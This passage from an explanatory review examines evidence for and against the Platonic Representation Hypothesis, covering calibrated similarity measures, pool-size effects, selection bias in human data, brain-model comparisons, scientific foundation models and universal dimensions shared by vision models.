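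To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their images, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They do this at least 200 times and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. A raw score s with threshold t becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), or 0 if s is below t. For example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the threshold is 0.2, and 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5.

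### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of one language model and one vision model. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of whole similarity structures, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. The models seemed to agree on which items are close together, but not on how close.

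Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present their result as a lack of evidence for global convergence rather than proof against it. This seems right, because the trend is reduced but still present, with a correlation of 0.45.

Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration may have removed part of the trend. The threshold for a best-of-all-layers score tends to come from the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small language model's best CKA score with a vision model is 0.50, and its highest chance level at any layer is 0.20. Its calibrated score is about 0.38. A larger model has a best score of 0.60, but one of its layers has a chance level of 0.45, so its calibrated score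 is about 0.27 and it appears to match the vision model less well. If the layer that produced the 0.60 has a chance level of only 0.20, calibrating that layer alone gives 0.50, which puts the larger model ahead.

Something like this happened in three of the four model families Shi and colleagues tested. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA score with vision models, using the best-of-all-layers method.

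| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In comparisons of only middle layers, or only last layers, the CKA trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. Whether models converge globally is therefore still an open question.

The reply also has weaknesses. It includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to reach statistical significance. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before picking the best pair, but it reversed, to −0.88.

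Another of their checks shows that trends in agreement can depend on how researchers clean the data, including the neighbour trend on which the Aristotelian hypothesis rests. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, when they trimmed extreme values as the original study did, agreement rose with model size on both CKA (a trend of 0.70) and the neighbour score (0.84). When they only scaled the vectors to equal length, without trimming, agreement fell with size on both measures (−1.00 and −0.92).

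### Agreement in a sparse sample

A thousand images are a small sample of the world. If the sample contains only two cars, any two models that can recognise a car will make them neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what happens when there are many cars. The vision model's nearest neighbour is another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car in any pose, so the two don't match even though both are sensible.

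Koepke and colleagues kept the original images as queries and enlarged the pool of possible neighbours. With 1,024 items in the pool, a vision model and a language model shared an average of 13.5% of each query's ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million items they shared 0.8%, so fewer than one query in ten had even a single neighbour in common. The overlap is still thousands of times the chance level. But as Koepke and colleagues point out, identical representations would agree whatever the size of the pool, so beating chance does not show convergence.

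Agreement was much more stable between models of the same kind. Two language models of different sizes agreed on an item's single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time, whether the pool held a thousand items or a million. Two vision models stayed between 35% and 45%. Between vision and language models, this agreement fell about fiftyfold as the pool grew. The drop remained when Koepke and colleagues reselected the layers at each pool size, when they tried other models, and when they replaced a million Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words. They also found it between text and video and between text and audio, in pools of up to 100,000 items.

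When the comparison uses the nearest 1% of items, which is 10,000 neighbours in a pool of a million, vision and language models agree about as well as they did in the small pool. The original experiments used ten neighbours among about a thousand items, which is also roughly 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" neighbourhoods of the Aristotelian hypothesis are really broad categories. In the pool of a million, stronger language models also agree more with vision models when the comparison uses the nearest 1%, but this trend disappears when it uses the nearest ten.

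Shi and colleagues accept that the score collapses but attribute this at least partly to a change of scale. A query's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger pool, so the score tests finer distinctions. In their experiment with up to 16,384 photographs, each doubling of the pool multiplied the agreement between vision and language models by about 0.67. The factor was 0.86 for pairs of vision models and 0.99 for language models that differed only in their random starting points. Chance agreement would give a factor of 0.5.

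This is a fair warning against comparing scores from pools of different sizes, but it doesn't show that models of different kinds agree on fine distinctions. Finding that out requires testing fine distinctions, and on those tests, pairs of the same kind agree well while mixed pairs agree poorly.

A more serious worry is that the neighbour score can fall even when the models' overall structures agree as well as before. When Koepke and colleagues matched each caption with up to twelve generated images instead of one, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA and RSA hardly changed. The extra images filled one another's neighbour lists on the vision side, but the captions had no such duplicates. Koepke and colleagues regard this as a defect of the measure. A low neighbour score in a crowded pool is therefore not enough to conclude that two models organise the world differently.

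### Newer language models

The original study predicted that language models would keep moving closer to vision models as they improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, 19 from that study and 36 newer ones. They fitted a straight line to the original 19, relating each model's benchmark score to its agreement with the vision model DINOv2, and measured how well the line predicted the newer models' agreement. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than using the newer models' average agreement for every model, and negative for worse predictions.

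| Benchmark | R² for newer models |
|---|---|
| WikiText (predicting text) | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.30 |
| ARC (science questions) | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −1.75 |

On the last four benchmarks, newer models that outscored the best of the original 19 did not agree more with DINOv2. This plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2. It also appeared among models without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning doesn't explain it. When agreement was measured with calibrated CKA or RSA instead of the neighbour score, the earlier trend did not hold on any of the six benchmarks.

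How much this counts against the Platonic hypothesis depends on whether one expects mathematical skill to raise agreement with vision models. A model can get better at arithmetic without learning anything about how scenes look, so its agreement with a vision model could easily stay the same. On the two benchmarks closest to plain language modelling, the neighbour trend partly continued. The vision model, DINOv2, stayed fixed throughout and may limit how high agreement can go. Koepke and colleagues leave the case where both models improve to future work. The newest language models they tested date from 2025 and are far weaker than today's best. The result still counts against the simpler expectation that better language models alone will keep raising agreement with vision models.

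### Broad categories and individual images

Koepke and colleagues then examined the remaining agreement using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, such as dog breeds and vehicle types. An AI model wrote captions of various lengths for the photographs. The researchers also measured how well good vision models agree with one another, as a ceiling for comparison.

Vision and language models reached 83–92% of that ceiling on CKA but only 51–58% on RSA. The scores differ so much because the main directions of variation dominate CKA, while RSA weights every pair of images equally. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three main directions in each model, the RSA score between vision and language was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they restored the others.

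Restoring those other directions barely affected the agreement between two vision models or between two language models, so the directions were not noise. Models of each kind share detailed structure that the other kind lacks. The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis predicts such systematic differences, whereas the Platonic view, as Bosch and colleagues read it, predicts noise.

A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can answer that captions leave things out, so the language models could not learn them. Longer captions did raise agreement, but the gains stopped at 100–250 words, with agreement still well below the ceiling. This weakens the answer but doesn't rule it out, because a single AI model wrote all the captions, and it may leave out the same features of a photograph whether it writes a hundred words or a thousand.

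Vision and language models agree more on how images relate within a class than on how individual images relate to images of other classes. When Koepke and colleagues computed RSA separately within each class, vision and language reached 77–85% of the ceiling, compared with 51–58% for all pairs together. The lower figure mostly reflects comparisons across classes, because with a thousand classes, nearly all pairs consist of images from different ones. When they averaged the images in each class and compared only the averages, the score rose to 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The models thus agree fairly well on how dogs in general relate to boats in general, but less on where a particular photograph belongs, perhaps because one model places a dog on a beach near seaside pictures while another places it near other dogs.

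### Relations without distances

The Aristotelian hypothesis contrasts local agreement with global agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this contrast confounds scale with sensitivity to distances. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If the neighbour score's trend survives calibration and CKA's does not, the reason could be either the scale or the distances.

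To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they chose the minimum spanning tree. Building one means linking the two closest items, then repeatedly adding the next shortest link that joins two separate groups, until everything is connected. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

The six objects from the hand-scored example show how this works, assuming each list of neighbours there runs from nearest to farthest. The picture model links apple to orange, orange to tennis ball, banana to spoon, and spoon to fork. A longer fifth link, say from orange to banana, joins the round things to the long things. The text model links apple to orange, orange to tennis ball, apple to banana, and spoon to fork. Its fifth link, say from spoon to banana, joins the cutlery to the rest. The two models share four of their five links, so the score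 is 0.8.

All 204 model pairs that Gröger et al. used beat chance on this tree score after calibration, and the score generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that models converge globally as well as locally when the comparison considers only which items are linked.

They then gave each shared link less credit the more the two models disagreed about its length. On a tolerant setting, a 10% mismatch in length keeps 91% of the credit. On a middle setting it keeps 39%, and on a strict one less than 0.01%. The scores fell accordingly:

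| Setting | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| tolerant | 86% | 83% |
| middle | 39% | 35% |
| strict | 6% | 6% |

Some drop is inevitable, since a stricter test always produces lower scores. A rough calculation suggests that the figures would look about like this if the lengths of shared links differed between models by a fifth on average. Whether a fifth is a lot depends on how much distances vary within a model, and in wide models they may not vary much. It is more informative that the trend with model size flattened as the test became stricter. Larger models agree more about which things go together, but it is much less clear that they agree more about how far apart those things are. You et al. found the same pattern with other distance measures, and between video and text.

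Within weeks, Shi and colleagues challenged the claim about global structure by pointing out that every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the example above, those links make up four of the five in each tree. In the real models, they make up about 88% of the links that vision and language share. The tree score therefore measures mostly the same thing as the neighbour score for a single neighbour. The remaining links join whole groups together, so they carry global information. Almost all pairs of models shared more of these links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that larger models share more of them.

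### An order of strength

Shi and colleagues think the studies conflict because their tests differ in strength. They arrange the tests in a lattice, where one test is above another if any two models that pass the first must also pass the second. Agreement on all distances is at the top, and agreement on their order, from shortest to longest, is lower. Below that, the lattice splits into two branches, one for neighbour lists and one for spanning trees, and passing a test on one branch does not guarantee passing a test on the other. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about agreement at the top, but its main evidence came from neighbour lists, which are near the bottom.

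The vision and language models with low CKA scores differ in which things they represent as more alike, not just in the scale of their distances. The lattice allows for a difference in scale alone, in which two models put all distances in the same order but stretch them differently, as two kinds of contrastive learner can. Such models would share every neighbour and every category despite a low CKA score. Shi and colleagues tested whether this was the case by looking for a curve that would convert one model's distances into the other's. The best rising curve explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did.

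### Sharing a category without sharing its divisions

Agreement between vision and language models is strongest for broad categories, which can be subdivided in many ways. If a vision model groups cars by pose and a language model groups them by manufacturer, they agree on the broad concept "car" but subdivide it differently. The difference is not just in how fine the groups are, because combining the pose groups would not produce the manufacturer groups. The examples show that this can happen, but the scores don't show how often, because a low score could also come from models that can make the same distinctions and weight them differently.

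The tests also cover a narrow range of concepts, mostly things that people can see or hear, because they use photographs, videos and sounds with descriptions. A model may place all cars near each other and still have an unfamiliar concept of a promise or a half-truth. The scores also don't compare either model with a person, even though ImageNet's classes are human categories.

Language models agree with one another much more closely. Koepke and colleagues gave six models from different developers the same ImageNet captions and found that they ordered the items within a class almost identically, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. These models do share fine structure, and they are the kind of system that people most often instruct in words. But they also learned from much the same human writing, which might be enough to explain the agreement.

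## Whether the agreement comes from the world or from human data

Photographs and captions raise the same problem as text, because people decide what goes into them. People photograph weddings more often than drains, and write captions that mention the bride but not the floor. Models trained on data with the same gaps and emphases could agree with one another and with people, even if a learner without that data would categorize things quite differently.

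Recording equipment suits human senses, and Ramidi and Scharp add that text, pictures and sound all pass through one kind of brain. Blind people use their visual cortex to read Braille, which suggests that the brain organises very different inputs in similar ways. The structure that models share may partly reflect this. Nearly all the data also come from a planet with a particular gravity, atmosphere and daylight, so even structure shared by every learner on Earth could be specific to those conditions.

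### Human data as evidence about the world

Human data are evidence about the world, since things that people encounter together tend to appear together in their texts and photographs. The world can therefore cause agreement among models through human data. People choose which events to record, and models learn from those records, so the important question is whether people's choices change which things seem to go together.

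Suppose 100 of 1,000 views of a harbour include a sunset and 100 include a sailing boat. The two are unrelated, so 10 views include both. Photographers capture all 10 of those because they make good pictures, but only one in ten of the rest.

| | Views | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| sunset and boat | 10 | 10 |
| sunset only | 90 | 9 |
| boat only | 90 | 9 |
| neither | 810 | 81 |
| total | 1,000 | 109 |

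In the harbour, sunsets and boats coincide exactly as often as chance predicts. Of the 109 photographs, 19 show a sunset, 19 show a boat, and 10 show both, which is about three times the chance rate. The pointwise mutual information between sunsets and boats is therefore 0 in the harbour but about 1.1 in the photographs. Any model that learns from the photographs which things appear together will treat sunsets and boats as related, and more capable models will learn the relation more exactly. The models will agree on a relation that comes from what photographers chose to photograph, not from the harbour itself.

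Human preferences don't always have this effect. If photographers took extra pictures of sunsets whether or not there was a boat, boats and sunsets would still appear together at the rate expected by chance. Selection also doesn't change what is in each photograph, so boats still float and light still follows the laws of optics. Human data are therefore good evidence about physical structure within a scene, but weaker evidence about associations that depend on what people find worth recording.

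Human descriptions of smells can be compared with the chemistry of the molecules, which does not depend on how people describe them. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study of thousands of odorous molecules in which chemically similar molecules tended to get similar descriptions, such as "citrus" or "woody". A program given only chemical features could predict the descriptions with a score of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These human categories therefore follow chemistry at least in part.

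### What each view predicts when the data change

| View | Models trained on different data | Models trained on non-human data, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| All good models approach one representation | grow more alike as they become more capable | no firm prediction, since people may not be at the endpoint |
| Human concepts are the ones any learner would find | share concepts wherever both sets of data contain evidence for them | approach human concepts of the things their data show |
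| Agreement reflects shared data and pressures | stay apart to the extent that their data and tasks differ | stay further from people than models trained on human data |
| Capable systems move past human concepts | may grow more alike | move away from people as they become more capable |

If agreement falls when the data change, that alone does not support the third view, because the new data may show different things. A model trained only on pictures of cells has had no chance to learn about dogs, and Huh and colleagues would not expect it to. To tell the views apart, researchers need to know whether they changed which part of the world the data show or only how people selected and recorded it.

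### Satellite images, cells and the human brain

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels, each on a different kind of image. The first learned from human-centred pictures from public Instagram posts, street views and the ImageNet collection, the second from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. All three had the same design and 300 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and each trained for the same number of steps on 10 million images.

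The team compared the models with recordings of brain activity from people looking at pictures. Eight people had each viewed 10,000 scenes during functional MRI, which shows where the brain is active, and four had viewed 22,500 pictures during magnetoencephalography, which shows when it is active. Using some of the pictures, they found the weighted sums of a model's internal numbers that best predicted brain activity. They then used the same weights to predict activity for the remaining pictures and correlated the predictions with the recordings.

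Training raised this score for all three kinds of image, so even the models trained on satellite and cell images learned something that human brains also represent. But the model trained on human-centred pictures scored higher than the other two in every brain region studied, from the first visual area of the cortex to a region in the frontal lobe.

Larger models also scored higher. The team trained four sizes on 1.7 billion human-centred images:

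| Parameters | Average correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The averages are low because they cover the whole cortex, including places where the model predicts little. A fiftyfold increase in model size raised the average by only 0.011, with most of the gain in higher-level regions. In a separate analysis of a version with 7 billion parameters, training raised the average from 0.03 to 0.09, and the score at the best-predicted spot in the brain reached 0.45.

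The view based on shared data predicts the effect of image type, but the experiment does not establish that view. The people in the scanners viewed everyday scenes and objects, which are much more like Instagram pictures than like cells, so the cell-trained model may have done worse simply because the test pictures were unfamiliar to it. The conference version, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (2026), acknowledges this possibility and adds that the advantage of training on Instagram pictures could come from simple features such as natural colours and textures, or from content typical of human life.

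The team also varied size only for models trained on human-centred pictures. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that larger models depend less on their particular data, so a larger satellite-trained model should narrow the gap, but the experiment did not test this. The score is also a looser test of similarity than RSA, because the fitted weights can stretch or shrink any direction in the model's representation. A high score shows that the model and the brain share information, but their similarity structures may still differ.

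In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 vision models and found that the choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect on how well a model predicted brain activity. Many models with clearly different representations predicted it about equally well. They suggest that the usual methods of matching models to brains may be too flexible.

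More human data does not always make a model more brain-like. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, researchers trained two network designs on four sets of images. Both designs predicted the activity of neurons in the primate visual system best after training on ImageNet, which has about a million images, even though another set had 3.5 billion images from Instagram. All four sets came from people, so the result shows only that some human collections produce more brain-like models than others.

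### Molecules and materials

Models of molecules also converge, which suggests that photographs and captions are not the only source of agreement. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take in a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, and others as the 3D positions of its atoms. On a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours, some pairs with one model of each kind agreed more than any pair of vision and language models in the original Platonic study. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones were more similar to the most accurate one.

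This is good evidence that convergence does not require everyday human data. But the test was favourable to convergence, because the small molecules were close to their most stable shapes, so the string and the atomic positions contained nearly the same information. This is close to the one-to-one observation that the Platonic derivation assumes. Chemists also influenced the training data by choosing which structures to include and calculating their energies with approximate theories.

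Training data still had a strong effect. On familiar materials, models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than models with the same design but different training data.

Edamadaka and colleagues also gave the models large organic molecules, which were unlike anything most of the materials models had trained on. Nearly all the models predicted energies poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information and lacked features needed to describe the molecules. The models now grouped by design instead of by training data. They agreed more on these molecules than on familiar materials when compared by whole similarity structures, but less when compared by near neighbours.

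High agreement among models can come from shared ignorance. Two people who know nothing about wine may both sort a cellar into red and white. Agreement is better evidence that models have found real structure when they also predict well.

These results provide little evidence about human concepts, because Edamadaka and colleagues did not compare the models with people. Most people have no view on which of two alloys is more like a third, but chemists do. Comparing chemists' judgments with the models' similarity structures would be a fairer test of whether human scientific concepts match the structure the models converge on.

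### Galaxies

Galaxies offer a closer link to human concepts because astronomers describe them with quantities that have proved useful across many instruments. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave images of the same galaxies from different telescopes to eleven families of models. Only two of the families had substantial training on astronomical data. The team then tried to predict three quantities from weighted sums of the models' internal numbers: a galaxy's redshift (how much its light has been stretched, which indicates its distance), the mass of its stars, and its rate of star formation relative to that mass.

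Larger models generally gave better predictions. Models that predicted better also tended to have neighbour lists more like those of other models, but similarity measured by CKA showed no reliable trend. The neighbour trend held even between images and spectra, which record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength. The model trained on galaxy images did no better than the general trend would predict.

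Although these models were trained on human pictures, they evidently learned structure that carries over to galaxies and fits quantities that astronomers use. But most of them had learned from similar pictures, which could explain part of their agreement. This objection applies less to the comparison with spectra, because the spectrum model had never received an image. Borrell and colleagues also chose the three quantities in advance, so their test could not reveal groupings that astronomers have not named.

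The DINOv3 family went against the trend. Its smaller models are trained to imitate a very large one. As their size increased, this shared training target made them more similar to that large model but less similar to models from other families.

Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, tested how much of this agreement is usable. In all 139 comparisons, which used 36 models, neighbour lists from different sky surveys agreed more than chance at some layer. They then fitted a redshift predictor to the vectors for one survey's images and applied it, unchanged, to the vectors for another's. The average R² was 0.50 within a survey, but between surveys R² was negative every time, with a median of −1.43, which is much worse than guessing the average redshift for every galaxy.

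A simple shift can produce this result. Suppose a model places three galaxies at 1, 2 and 4 along a line using images from one telescope, and at 11, 12 and 14 using images from another. The neighbours are the same, but a rule fitted to the first positions to predict redshift will be wrong for every galaxy when applied to the second. Subtracting 10 from the second positions would correct this, so the rule can fail even when the information is present. Two sets of representations can therefore agree on neighbours and still need a translation before a concept defined in one works in the other.

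Duraphe and colleagues also found no increase in agreement as models got larger, after accounting for vector width and architecture type. The astronomy evidence for agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence for convergence.

The models have not become interchangeable either. *Gestalt* (Smith and Sourav, 2026) combined the representations of 22 models and got better results than any single model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxies' properties and shapes. The combination worked better when the models' architectures were more varied. Smith and Sourav treat each model as a noisy view of one common structure, but the result would be much the same if each model held some information that the others lacked.

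### Simulated worlds

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds several world models, each by training a new predictor on top of a different, fixed vision model. The predictors learned five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze, pushing a block and moving a rope.

After one pass through the training data, the predictors usually agreed with each other less than the vision models they were built on did. After ten passes, their agreement had often risen again, although the predictors had not generally become more like their own vision models. This suggests that learning to predict the same world created some of the agreement. The predictor built on ResNet, an older type of vision model, remained unlike the others, and training for up to 50 passes did not steadily increase agreement.

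Some of the shared structure was useful for planning. Li and colleagues used model stitching to join the first half of one predictor to the second half of another. One hybrid succeeded in 90% of maze trials and 62% of trials in a harder task with a wall. Two other hybrids, whose first half came from a weaker planner, almost always failed the wall task.

The experiment separates the effect of learning a world's dynamics from that of inheriting a vision model's representation, but it does not separate the effect of the world from that of the data. Every predictor learned the same tasks from the same recordings, so some agreement would be expected under all four views. Li and colleagues did not compare the predictors with people, and the shared structure might only concern how these particular objects move.

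### Tests that could separate the explanations

Ramidi and Scharp propose building simulated worlds in which researchers know the hidden factors behind every picture, sound and description. Researchers could train a separate model on each medium and check whether the models recover those factors. They could then add noise to one medium, or leave parts of the world out of it, and see when the models' representations stop agreeing.

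They also propose comparing data from different cultures and species. A comparison can rule out a condition as the explanation only if that condition differs between the groups. If models trained on texts from unrelated cultures agree, shared customs cannot be the whole explanation, but shared human bodies still could be. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, report that language models can predict visual brain responses in monkeys as well as in people. Monkeys have no language, so the match does not depend on language having shaped the brain. But monkeys and people have similar visual systems, so the match might not hold for a very different animal.

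A good first step would be to extend Raugel and colleagues' experiment by training models of every size on each kind of image and scanning people while they look at satellite and cell images as well as everyday ones. If the human-centred model lost its advantage on the other images, familiarity with the test pictures would probably explain that advantage. If the advantage remained but shrank as the models grew, that would favour the Platonic view.

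A simulated world would let researchers keep the contents fixed and change only how pictures of them are selected. For one set of pictures, people would explore the world and photograph whatever they liked. For the other, cameras would take pictures at random places, times and heights. Models of several sizes would each learn from one set. Researchers would then use test pictures from both sets to compare the models with one another and with people who had explored the same world.

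If the world produces the agreement, the two groups of models should become more alike as they get larger, and both should match people. If human selection produces it, the groups should stay apart, and only the models trained on people's photographs should match people closely. The groups could also converge on a structure that people do not share, which would be evidence that convergence does not imply human concepts. The researchers would know how often things really occur together, so they could also find associations like the one between sunsets and boats and check which models had learned them.

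The designers of such a world would tend to fill it with objects that already have names. They could instead generate unfamiliar objects by random rules, but human participants would then need time to form concepts of them before the comparison would be fair.

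## Whether the structure models share matches the way people sort things

If AI models are converging on human concepts, people should recognise the structure that the models share. In May 2026, Hebart's team tested this by comparing human judgments with the universal dimensions of 162 vision models, which are the components of similarity structure that recur across models. People recognised nearly all of the most widely shared components. But the components specific to single models influenced the models' similarity structures just as much, and people could not interpret most of them.

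### Finding what recurs

The images came from THINGS, a database that covers 1,854 kinds of object. The team used 12 photographs of each kind, 22,248 in all, and took each model's vectors from the layer just before its output. They scored the similarity of every pair of images from 0 to 1, then looked for 50 dimensions that would reproduce those scores. Each dimension gives every image a loading w of zero or more, and the similarity of images x and y is roughly

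w₁(x)w₁(y) + w₂(x)w₂(y) + … + w₅₀(x)w₅₀(y).

Suppose a model had only two dimensions, food and roundness. A banana loads 1 on food and 0 on roundness, a tennis ball loads 0 and 1, and an apple loads 0.7 on both. The apple has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the others, while the banana and the ball have a similarity of 0. Loadings are never negative, so one dimension cannot cancel out another, and the dimensions tend to correspond to properties of things.

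To compare two models, the team paired their dimensions one to one and scored each pair by the squared cosine of the loadings. If one dimension picks out the apple, orange and banana, and its partner picks out the apple, orange and tennis ball, they share two of three objects and score 2² / (3 × 3) = 0.44. Two dimensions that each picked three of six objects at random would score 0.30 on average, so the team calibrated the scores against shuffled images. A dimension's universality is its average score across the other 161 models.

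The universality of dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Independent runs of the same model typically matched at 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions differ considerably between models. Most models had some dimensions that many other models shared and some that hardly any did.

### What people saw in the dimensions

The team then showed people the 64 images with the highest loadings on a dimension and asked whether the images shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both, or neither. People labelled 1,059 dimensions this way. They found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, they found a shared object or concept, sometimes along with a shared visual appearance.

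Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 162 models. The correlation was 0.74 for predicting the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of human choices and the less universal half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

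The dimensions that made no sense to raters were mostly ones that few other models had. This counts against one version of the fourth view, in which models converge on concepts that people lack. If today's vision models were doing this, raters should have found many universal dimensions that made no sense to them.

However, universal dimensions do not dominate a model's similarity structure. Hebart's team removed each dimension in turn and measured how much less accurately the rest reproduced the model's similarities. The loss had almost no correlation with universality (0.01). So when a model represents two images as similar, the reason is as likely to be a dimension peculiar to that model as one people would recognise.

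Universality was also unrelated to a model's number of parameters (a correlation of 0.08) and to its accuracy at classifying images (−0.04). These results fit poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, under which better models should have more in common. No single design choice explained universality, but narrow training seemed to reduce it. Among networks with the same design, trained on the same images for different tasks, average universality for each type of task was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the models. The network in this group that learned to classify objects scored highest, and the one that learned to remove noise from pictures scored lowest. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks of the same kind trained on varied objects scored about 0.10. Bosch and colleagues would expect such differences if agreement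 depends on shared tasks and data.

### Images chosen by noun

THINGS covers the kinds of object for which people have everyday nouns. It has twelve photographs for each noun and none of objects that fall between them, so the images already come in clusters that match human vocabulary. A model that groups images at all can easily group these by noun. Among the most universal tenth of dimensions, 78% of the variation in loadings was between kinds of object and 22% was between photographs of the same kind. Some of that pattern must come from the way the images were collected.

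Suppose the team had used 22,248 photographs of bare ground taken at random places. Models might still have shared dimensions, perhaps for mixtures of dampness, slope and grain size that affect how the ground reflects light. Few raters would have had a word for these dimensions, and more of the universal dimensions might have ended up under "neither".

At least 64 of the 162 models also learned from human categories, because they were trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's thousand classes, most of which are everyday nouns. Hebart's team repeated the analysis with ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in cluttered rooms and from odd angles, and the ranking of models stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.81). This rules out the neat framing of the THINGS photographs as the explanation, but ObjectNet also shows objects that people have names for. The team acknowledge that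 most of their models were built for tasks people find useful, and they propose testing models on images with little human relevance.

### Dimensions that networks share with the brain

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, reached a similar result with brain scans. They examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks that differed in their random starting points, designs or tasks. They scored each dimension twice, once by how well other networks' activity could predict it and once by how well human brain activity could. The brain data came from scans of eight people viewing the same 872 photographs.

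Most dimensions were idiosyncratic, meaning they could not be predicted from other networks or from brains. A small number could be predicted well from both. Hardly any could be predicted from brains but not from other networks, so a feature that a network shares with people is almost always one it also shares with other networks.

Networks with random, untrained connections also shared dimensions because they received the same photographs, but these dimensions were much less like anything in the brain and reflected features such as gradients of brightness. In trained networks, the hundred most universal dimensions of a late layer grouped photographs into people, animals, food and sports. The similarities between photographs on these dimensions correlated at 0.35 with the similarities between captions people had written for the photographs, compared with 0.00 for the hundred least universal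 dimensions.

When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, its RSA score with the visual cortex did not fall, and on average rose slightly. The usual scores for agreement between networks and brains therefore depend on a few broad distinctions, much like the agreement Koepke and colleagues found between vision and language models.

A LessWrong post about the paper *Universal dimensions of visual representation* calls it some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Because no brain data was used to train the networks, the paper does support human-compatibility, the premise that is hardest to test. But the networks in the main comparisons were all trained on the same photographs. In a preliminary check, Chen and Bonner compared four networks trained on separate collections of objects, scenes, faces and places, and again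 found some shared dimensions, which were the most brain-like. People took all of those photographs, though, so the check doesn't show what a network would learn from images that nobody chose.

### The same properties with different weights

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on Hebart's study, had earlier compared people and a network dimension by dimension in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They gave the odd-one-out task to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. For each of 20 million triplets of photographs, they paired the two with the most similar vectors and counted the third as the network's choice. They then found the dimensions that best explained the network's choices and those that best explained 4.7 million choices by people.

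The network's representation had 70 dimensions and the human one had 68. Many looked alike, including ones for food, roundness and transparency. Overall, the two similarity structures correlated at 0.55. Two experts then labelled each dimension without knowing whether it came from a person or a network. Most of the human dimensions were about what things are, while most of the network's were about how things look, or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. The bias was weaker, but still present, in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

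Even dimensions that seemed to match had different contents. People and the network both had a dimension for animals, but some photographs of animals scored very low on the network's version, while cages and wire mesh scored high. This is plausibly because photographs of animals often include cages, which would make it another case of models learning an association from what people photograph. The network's dimension for string also included thin, curvy objects that were not string.

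Mahner and colleagues found the mismatch only when they looked for photographs on which the network and people disagreed. They had already tried several standard methods for interpreting networks, such as generating images that score as high as possible on a dimension, and these had seemed to confirm the human labels. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring photographs would have labelled the network's dimension "animals" and concluded that the network had the human concept. Hebart's raters also saw only the highest-scoring images, so some of the dimensions they recognised may have similar flaws.

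The 2024 result that networks favour appearance is compatible with the 2026 result that the dimensions networks share are mostly conceptual. Each network has conceptual dimensions that it shares with other networks and with people, and other dimensions that concern appearance or that nobody can interpret. The second group contributes as much as the first to the network's similarity structure, but people give it much less weight.

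### How categories relate to one another

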